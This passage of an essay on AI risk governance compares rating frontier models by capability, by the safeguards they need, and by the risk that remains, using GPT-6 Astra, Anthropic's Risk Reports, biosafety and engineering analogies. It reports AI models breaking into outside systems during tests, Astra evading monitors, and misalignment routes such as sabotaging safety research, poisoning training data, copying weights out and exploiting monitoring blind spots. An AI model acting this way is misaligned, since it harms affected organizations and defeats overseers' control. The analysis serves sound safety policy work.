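OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. This avoids some of the trouble GINA has with "mild asthma", since a model below High has no label that people could mistake for an assurance of safety.

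Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, defines them as levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". To set a level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It has levels for misuse, research that speeds up AI development, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

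These thresholds leave out the model's safeguards, but they depend on conditions outside the model. OpenAI measures the High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. If defenders improve, a "hardened" computer system will be harder to break into in a few years, so a model with the same skill might no longer meet the cyber threshold.

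OpenAI also links each level to safeguards. A model with High capability needs protection against theft during development. If that capability is in biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

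A developer therefore considers safeguards when it sets a threshold. But it rates the model on what the model can do and presumes from this that stronger safeguards are necessary, without first establishing the least demanding set that would work.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinions and several days of internal tests.

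OpenAI acted on this provisional rating at once. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use in which Astra could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

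OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that, for two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of publication. The rating was only part of the reason, since OpenAI agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. But the company attributed some measures to the rating itself, including the wider monitoring of Astra and the strictest security for work involving it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

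OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

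These results show a large increase in ability, but it still took some judgement to conclude that Astra was Critical. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, whereas the first condition refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside tester, reported mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on one set of scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent, and Astra discovered several zero-days. On a harder set of tasks involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results don't prove that Astra could break into almost anything, but the threshold doesn't require that, and when a rating is meant to trigger precautions, it makes sense to resolve doubts in favour of the higher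 rating.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the provisional rating. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the released version could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits.

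OpenAI had less of a plan for a Critical model than this sequence suggests. Under the 2025 framework, it is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI described the protections for Astra and judged them sufficient, but didn't set out a general standard for the next Critical model to meet.

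OpenAI has since been working on new rules. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. No replacement for the 2025 framework seems to have appeared by early December, so its thresholds are still current.

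### The UK's test with safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published stronger outside evidence of what Astra can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest AISI had built. Its designers gave it strong security controls and left no deliberate way in. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a much easier network, one that was small and weakly defended.

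The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and let them work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

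This is good evidence for the second Critical condition, which concerns complete attacks on hardened targets. But as Thesis9 also points out, the network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute stresses that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, so the results don't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a company.

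For someone who favours capability ratings, the purpose of the test is to show what an attacker might gain by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, and to warn people who have no control over those safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. GPT-6 Astra had been released three months earlier, and the warning would have been more useful before then.

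### Does capability show how hard a model is to contain?

The main objection to rating models by capability is that capability is a poor guide to how hard the danger is to contain. Two models with the same hacking skills could differ greatly in how reliably they refuse criminals, how often they exceed their instructions, and how many people can use them, just as two patients with the same symptoms may need very different treatment. In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its authorized limits more reliably than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

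OpenAI's policy also allows the safeguards required for a given rating, such as Critical, to change while the model's capability stays the same. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

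It also doesn't settle how sure a developer must be that the protection works. Zach Stein-Perlman's April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards "don't say anything about level of assurance" and so don't commit the company to much. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but lets its own leaders decide what is sufficient.

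A defender of capability ratings can accept all of this and reply that the rating serves a different purpose. OpenAI was in the position of Ines's doctor choosing a starting dose. On August 7 it didn't know exactly what it would take to contain Astra, but it knew enough to isolate the model and protect the weights. If it had waited to find out which safeguards were necessary, Astra would have spent more time under weaker controls. Starting with too much protection has drawbacks, such as the extra computing and the interruptions OpenAI expects to legitimate security work. But the company can reduce the protection later, while it may not be able to undo a major cyberattack.

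I find no good answer to this reply as far as timing is concerned.

The case for rating by capability is less convincing about how much protection a model needs, and it relies on the developer estimating capability correctly. According to Constantin's August report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Rating by needed safeguards would not remove this problem, because a developer that underestimates a model will probably underestimate the safeguards it needs too. But even a correct capability rating does not determine how much protection is enough. OpenAI had to settle that for Astra by strengthening the safeguards over several weeks, testing them, and judging them good enough for release.

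## The case for rating AI models by the safeguards they need

OpenAI first rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and then worked out how much protection it needed. A developer could instead rate a model by the least demanding safeguards that make a particular use of it tolerably safe, much as doctors grade asthma by the treatment it needs. Nobody appears to have published exactly this scheme for AI, but a few published schemes come close, and biologists and engineers have long used similar ones for other dangers.

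### The rating as a formula

Suppose a developer lists the available sets of safeguards from least to most demanding and calls them S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ. S₀ means no special protection. The rating N is then:

> N(m, u) = the smallest i for which R(m, u, Sᵢ) ≤ T
>
> N(m, u) = n + 1 if no set on the list meets this condition

Here m is the model, and u is what the developer would like to do with it, such as offering it to the public as an online service or publishing its weights, before adding any restrictions. R(m, u, Sᵢ) is the risk that remains with the safeguards in set Sᵢ in place, for example the expected number of severe events per year. T is the tolerable risk, in the same unit.

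The figures below are invented. They describe a model that its developer wants to offer to the public online.

| Set | Safeguards | Severe events expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | None | 0.05 |
| S₁ | Refusals | 0.01 |
| S₂ | S₁ plus classifiers and monitoring | 0.002 |
| S₃ | S₂ plus vetting of users and strong protection of the weights | 0.00008 |
| S₄ | S₃ plus isolation from the internet, with access for the developer's staff only | 0.00001 |

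If the tolerable risk is 0.0001 events a year, or one in 10,000 years, the model's rating is 3. The risk with S₂ would be twenty times that level. A cautious developer might apply S₄, but the rating would still be 3, just as a patient on twice the necessary dose does not have more severe asthma.

A model gets the top grade, here 5, if even S₄ leaves too much risk. GINA gives the same grade to asthma that needs the strongest treatment and asthma that resists it, but for AI it makes sense to separate the two. A developer can go ahead with a model that needs S₄ if it applies S₄, but should not go ahead with a use that would be too risky under any available safeguards.

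The formula works only if someone fixes T beforehand and can estimate R for safeguards that may not have been tried yet. The list of sets also has to stay the same, or a "3" this year may not mean the same as a "3" next year. GINA has this problem when treatment steps change between editions. And a more demanding set must never leave more risk than a less demanding one. This can fail. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, for example, warns that several layers of protective clothing can make laboratory workers clumsier and so more likely to have an accident.

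Most advanced models pose several dangers. A developer can work out N separately for each danger, using a tolerable risk set for that danger, and take the highest result as the overall rating. If the hacking risk requires S₃ and the biological risk requires S₁, the model needs S₃, which also covers the biological risk as long as a stronger set of safeguards never increases any risk.

### What counts as more demanding

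Doctors can rank most inhaled treatment by dose, but AI safeguards have no common unit. One safeguard might be more demanding than another because it costs more to run, delays release longer, makes the model less useful, or reduces risk more. Monitoring adds to a developer's computing costs, but users might hardly notice it. Blocking a model from writing exploits may be cheaper, but it stops security researchers from using the model for some legitimate work.

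Ranking safeguards by strength is difficult because a safeguard's strength depends on the danger. Encrypting the weights does nothing to stop a customer who asks how to grow a pathogen. A classifier can block that question, but it is useless against someone who has stolen the weights.

A safeguard's strength also depends on how the developer releases the model. For models whose weights anyone can download, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that removing hazardous material from the training data is among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. A classifier offers little protection, since people who run their own copy can leave it out. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, the classifier might be the stronger safeguard, because a model trained on filtered data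 can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and a classifier might catch the request.

Ranking by burden also has gaps. One set of safeguards is clearly less demanding than another if it is no worse in cost, delay or lost usefulness and better in at least one of them. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Suppose a model with strong hacking skills would be tolerable under either of two arrangements. The developer could give vetted security professionals full access, or give everyone access with exploit-writing blocked. The professionals would prefer the first arrangement and everyone else the second, so neither is clearly less demanding. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order, and it may have no single "least demanding" set that works.

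*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how nuclear power and other safety-critical industries arrange their safety measures in a hierarchy. It tries a similar ranking for AI, in rough order of effectiveness, starting with measures applied to training data, then those applied to the model, the surrounding system and the wider world. Many countries have a hierarchy of laboratory controls too, but the WHO manual warns against assuming that one kind of control is always preferable to another. The example of classifiers and filtered data supports the WHO's caution.

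A developer can put the sets in a single order by nesting them, as in the invented table, so that each set contains everything in the one below. But a model may need only one item from a high set. If theft were the only serious danger, the model would need the strong protection for its weights that comes with S₃, but S₃ would also require the developer to vet every user. Separate lists for misuse, theft and misbehaviour by the model itself would avoid this. The model might then be rated 1 for misuse and 3 for theft. Separate ratings are less convenient than a single number, but they show which kind of protection is missing, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to spend money on.

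### What the rating is good for

The main advantage is that people can act on the rating directly. A rating of 3 identifies the safeguards a model needs, whereas a "High" capability rating describes what the model can do, and a reader has to consult the developer's policy to find out which safeguards follow. An inspector can also use the safeguard rating to check whether a model is adequately protected. For example, a model that needs S₃ but is running with S₂ is under-protected.

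In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for linking safeguards to risk levels in advance. They report on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held on how to standardize such levels. Their tiers depend on expected harm, and each tier comes with specified safeguards, so companies have to plan their responses before a dangerous model arrives. They say a company should not deploy a system if safeguards can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level, which would also be the advice for a model in the top grade.

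A second advantage is that needed safeguards offer a common scale for very different dangers. The dangers of persuasion and hacking skills are hard to compare directly, but we can compare how much protection each skill requires. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used green, yellow and red zones for seven areas of risk. Most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, while none had reached yellow for cyberattacks. The report explains yellow partly by the safeguards that follow from it, which are closer monitoring and controlled deployment.

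A common scale would also help people compare companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes three developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the models might help with weapons. OpenAI treated its models as "High capability", Anthropic released its model at "AI Safety Level 3", and Google DeepMind's model triggered an "early warning alert". An outsider can't easily tell from these labels whether one model needed more protection than another.

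The rating also depends on who can use a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns risk tiers to biological AI by combining the ability to cause harm, the accessibility of the model and the possible consequences. Its tiers depend on context, so the same ability can fall into different tiers. If the developer in the invented example published the model's weights instead of offering an online service, it could no longer rely on classifiers, monitoring or vetting, so the same model would probably get the top grade for that use.

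Rating models by the safeguards they need also accounts for theft, one of the best reasons for rating them by raw capability. The remaining risk of an online service includes the chance that someone steals the weights, multiplied by the harm the thief could do without any safeguards. A very capable model therefore needs strong security even if its refusals are excellent.

Finally, the rating does not fall just because the safeguards are working. Daniel's asthma is still graded severe after a year without trouble, and a model that has caused no harm under S₃ still has a rating of 3 if S₂ would leave too much risk. A manager who saw only the clean record might decide that the vetting was unnecessary. The rating can fall if, for example, better classifiers make S₂ sufficient.

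### The closest published scheme

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, come closest to rating models in this way. They sort models with downloadable weights into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights with basic safety practices, documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Release in stages, to vetted users or through an online service, with safeguards by the developer and by sites that host the model |
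| Red | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone covers risks that are tolerable only with these extra measures, and the red zone resembles the top grade. The framework gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Because of the model's possible harmful uses, Z.AI had vetted security partners test it first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

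Tse and colleagues also argue that a model with downloadable weights should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than one kept behind an online service, because publishing the weights makes them available to everyone at once. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it and post the altered model for others to download. They also consider the state of society, because a country with better defences can absorb more risk from the same model.

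The framework still differs from the proposal. Developers first judge how large the risk is and then use the zone to choose safeguards, rather than looking for the least demanding set that would be enough. The yellow zone also covers arrangements as different as a small trial with auditors and a widely available online service.

Some experts already include safeguards when they define a capability threshold. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) told their 166 respondents that the term meant a threshold based on "model capabilities and adequate mitigations". They acknowledged that others base the threshold on capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it.

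### Dangerous organisms and safe laboratories

Biologists use separate scales for the danger of an organism and the protection a laboratory provides. Risk groups classify organisms by factors such as how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists. Biosafety levels classify laboratories by their equipment, barriers and working rules. An organism in group 3 does not always need a level 3 laboratory, even though both scales traditionally run from 1 to 4.

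The WHO manual calls this a misconception. The risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how competent they are. A sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus does not endanger laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The fourth edition of the manual, published in 2020, therefore starts from the planned work. Staff estimate the initial risk without any controls, decide what risk is acceptable, and choose controls to reduce the risk to that level. They then estimate the risk again. If it is still too high, they must add controls or stop the work.

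The manual illustrates this with an organism that spreads through the air, can infect people in small doses and responds to available treatment:

| Work | Initial risk | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing the organism on solid material to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements and respiratory protection | Low |
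| Growing less than 50 millilitres to study the strain | High | Core requirements and a biological safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Core requirements, a cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |

The organism is equally dangerous in every row, but the controls change with the work. This is a good precedent for rating a model and its use together. A model may need very little protection when it summarizes documents on an isolated computer, but a great deal when thousands of strangers can direct it to act on the internet.

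The WHO has three broad categories of controls: core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures. Staff choose among the heightened measures according to the particular danger. For example, a procedure that releases droplets calls for equipment that captures them. The WHO thus keeps a rough order from core to maximum but doesn't try to rank everything in between. AI developers might do the same if they can't agree on a finer order.

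### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design automatic safety systems calculate how much protection is needed. Their main international standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), the level sets how unlikely the function must be to fail dangerously.

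*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives these bands for functions that act only when something goes wrong:

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

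Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains how engineers reach the level. They first estimate the risk from the equipment without counting any safety systems, then divide it by the tolerable risk:

> Risk reduction factor = initial risk ÷ tolerable risk

Suppose a tank would burst once in 20 years without protection (0.05 times a year), and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years (0.0001 times a year). The safety function must reduce the rate by a factor of 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500. It may therefore fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band.

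The band alone is too broad to guarantee safety. A function that reduced the risk by only 200 times would also be in the SIL 2 band but would leave 0.00025 bursts a year, two and a half times the tolerable rate. Engineers therefore need to keep the figure of 500 as well as the level. The invented AI model above has the same initial and tolerable risks, so it needs the same 500-fold reduction. S₂ reduces its risk by only 25 times, while S₃ reduces it by 625 times.

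Engineers can also divide the risk reduction among several systems. If the tank had a mechanical relief valve that failed one time in ten, the valve would reduce the risk tenfold, and the electronic function would only need to provide a further 50-fold reduction, which is SIL 1. In Lundteigen's own example, a tank needs a 2,000-fold reduction. Engineers could use a single SIL 3 function, or combine a SIL 2 function with another system that fails at most 5 percent of the time.

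The multiplication works only if the systems fail independently, which is a serious problem for AI. If refusals and a classifier each stop nine out of ten dangerous requests, together they might let through only one in a hundred. But if the requests that get past the refusals also get past the classifier, one in ten still succeeds. Attackers make this more likely by looking for prompts that defeat both, a danger that doesn't arise when the hazard is rising pressure in a tank.

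The IEC's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) includes qualitative ways of choosing a level, which don't rely on exact figures. According to Lundteigen, a higher level also brings stricter rules for design, software and working practices, since failure probabilities don't capture every kind of fault. An AI scheme could likewise require more thorough testing at higher ratings, even if nobody could state an exact failure rate.

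The standard also has something like a top grade. If a function would have to fail less than once in 100,000 times, engineers consider the target unrealistic and redesign the system. Some industries won't even rely on SIL 4.

A SIL rates the safety function and not the tank, while the AI proposal rates the model itself. That would be like calling the tank "a tank that needs SIL 2 protection". An earlier paper, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), applied SILs to AI in the original way, to systems that perform a safety task themselves, such as driving a car or giving medicine to a patient. Those systems have to be reliable, whereas in the proposal the AI is the source of the danger and the safeguards have to be reliable.

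*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that standards like SILs could be useful for advanced AI, despite long-standing reservations about such standards. It names Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as possible counterparts. The resemblance is only partial, because Google DeepMind's levels describe dangerous capabilities and aren't calculated by dividing an estimated risk by a tolerable one.

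### Is the rating circular?

A critic could object that the rating is circular. The model is risky because it needs strong safeguards, and it needs strong safeguards because it is risky. If that were the only basis for the rating, it would add nothing to the developer's existing opinion of the model.

The tank example shows why this is wrong. The tank's initial risk depends on how often the pressure rises and what happens when it does. The tolerable risk depends on how many accidents people decide to accept. Lundteigen notes that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a platform's main safety functions, such as its escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can apply that limit to a platform without knowing which safety systems it will have. They can then work out the required level from the initial and tolerable risks, neither of which depends on that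 level.

Doctors also judge asthma control by signs other than the dose, so they can find that a dose is too low. An AI developer that has fixed how much risk it will tolerate can likewise find that its safeguards are too weak, or stronger than necessary.

But the rating depends on a value judgement about how much risk is tolerable. If the company in the tank example tolerated 0.001 bursts a year, it would need a 50-fold reduction and SIL 1. If it tolerated only 0.00001, the same tank would need a 5,000-fold reduction and SIL 3. A rating by needed safeguards therefore means little unless the developer states the tolerable risk beside it.

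A developer may need to keep improving safety even after meeting a stated risk limit. Lundteigen describes a British principle under which companies must keep reducing risks in a middle range until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, a developer might have to add an inexpensive safeguard even when the remaining risk was below the upper limit. The rating would then set the minimum protection, and the developer could still owe its users and the public more.

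### When nobody has agreed on the tolerable risk

The reasoning becomes circular when a company decides what risk is tolerable by looking at the safeguards it already has. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve AI companies and found that none stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came fairly close, with a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI also defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't state what probability of it is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies without an explicit tolerance define acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards they choose.

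If whatever risk a company's safeguards leave counts as tolerable, the company can never find those safeguards insufficient and never has to use the top grade. A careless company could even give its models lower ratings than a careful one does, only because it accepted more danger. The WHO manual similarly tells laboratories not to raise the risk they accept just to avoid paying for controls.

There is no agreed figure that would prevent this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that there is no consensus on what risk is acceptable, or even a clear framework for deciding. Schuett and colleagues found that experts generally wanted several groups to set thresholds, not companies or governments alone, but did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds. Caputo and colleagues call the choice an important political question that governments have so far left to the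 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the EU's code of practice asks developers for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk. Such thresholds would make the assumption visible, but two companies could still choose different figures.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that developers of advanced AI also have no standard for how much safety assurance is enough. One company might accept S₂ because its best estimate is just below the limit, while another insists on S₃ because the estimate could be wrong. They would rate the same model differently even if they agreed on T.

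We can compare some models without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. If one model leaves more risk than another under every set of safeguards, its rating will never be lower, whatever limit people choose. In other cases, which model needs more protection depends on the limit. Suppose a second model would cause 0.004 severe events a year with S₁, 0.003 with S₂ and 0.00005 with S₃. If the limit is 0.005 events a year, it needs only S₁, while the model in the earlier table needs S₂. If the limit is 0.0025, the second model needs S₃, while the model in the earlier table still needs only S₂.

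## The case for rating the risk that remains after safeguards

The harm an AI model does comes from whatever gets past its safeguards. A third way of rating models is therefore to estimate the risk that remains with their safeguards in place. A model that could explain how to make a biological weapon would get a low rating if its safeguards almost always kept that information from the people who would use it. A weaker model that anyone could download and run without safeguards might get a higher rating.

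The risk that remains after safeguards is like asthma control, which a doctor can judge at any time. Ines's asthma has no severity grade, but her doctor can tell her today that it is uncontrolled and that she could have an attack. A developer can likewise estimate the remaining risk under today's safeguards without first finding out whether weaker ones would be enough. But the rating, like asthma control, can change quickly, since a model's remaining risk can rise overnight if someone publishes a new jailbreak.

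### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI once based its main decisions on a rating of this kind. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Testers scored a model in each area as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards, which OpenAI called "mitigation", and once after. For the score before safeguards, they used versions of the model that OpenAI had trained further to bring out dangerous abilities.

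The second score, given after mitigation, determined what OpenAI could do with a model. OpenAI could release the model only if it scored medium or lower in every area, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The first score still mattered for protecting the model against theft.

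OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. It explained that protecting stronger models would take more planning and coordination, and that more frequent releases required tests it could run at a larger scale. It also wanted to clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards were related, and pointed out that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability.

That last point shows a weakness in the second score. Suppose a model can write exploits, and OpenAI responds by monitoring accounts and banning criminals. The risk falls, but the model can still write exploits, so a scale that describes ability is poorly suited to recording the improvement. Under the current framework, the model would stay High. OpenAI still judges the remaining risk when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it no longer scores that risk.

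### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes the most detailed ratings of remaining risk. It tried out the method in October 2025 in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. After considering the model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic published its first full Risk Report in February 2026 and plans a new one every three to six months.

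Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to July 15. It deals with misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, with separate ratings for known and novel weapons. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. One of these, Model 2, is slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2. An unreleased model can still do harm, because staff give it access to code and computers.

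The section on misalignment has the most formal method. The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could hold back effort on safety research, hide flaws in code, poison the training data of future models, or copy its own weights to an outside computer.

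Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and, in outline, estimates the risk from each as a product:

> Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × chance that nobody stops the harm

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that nobody stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
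| Unknown, severe and present across most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low when combined with expected harm | (see previous column) | Low |

The argument about stopping harm is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, with many attempts taking place where Anthropic monitors, so the monitors would probably catch at least one and staff could then intervene. If each attempt independently had a 20 percent chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one in ten would be 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the model had found a blind spot in the monitoring, all ten might go undetected. Catching a later attempt is also little use if the first does irreversible damage, and Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats.

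The low rating in the second row of the table depends much less on safeguards. Anthropic is only moderately confident that it could stop a model that was misaligned across most situations, so the rating relies on such a model being very unlikely to exist. Anthropic has seen no sign of one among its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see.

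This evidence is reassuring only if models can't hide what they are doing. Anthropic's first claim is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic lists among its assessment's limitations that this claim may be wrong. OpenAI's finding that Astra could sometimes evade monitors makes that possibility harder to dismiss, although Astra is another company's model and the testers had told it to try.

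### What made the ratings worse

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. On July 30 Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the open internet.

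Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

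Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February, when nobody at the company knew about the January incident. A remaining-risk rating is based partly on the problems people have noticed, so a company that searches badly may rate its models as safer than one that searches well. The much larger second search is good evidence that Anthropic has now found the worst cases of this type, though it depended on Claude to recognize misbehaviour by other Claude models.

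Anthropic made a second revision after finding that a safeguard had not been running on some conversations. It uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), once Anthropic noticed the gap, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. No rating rose above "low".

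Doctors have the same problem with patients who collect their inhalers but don't use them. Continued wheezing can warn the doctor, but nobody may notice when a classifier is off, because most users never ask about weapons. A developer rating the remaining risk therefore has to check both that nothing has gone wrong and that the safeguards are working.

The ratings for automated AI research are also uncertain. The same blog post gives the August rating as "low", with less confidence than before because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. It describes the rating as unchanged, but according to METR, Anthropic argued in the February report that the risk was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen additional private material, says of the February version, "We do not think the report adequately supports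 its conclusion." This is an objection to the argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

Outside review is valuable here because Anthropic is rating its own products. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided one in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the August report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to think them useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he notes that the company disclosed a good deal that it had no obligation to, some of it alarming.

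### Safety cases

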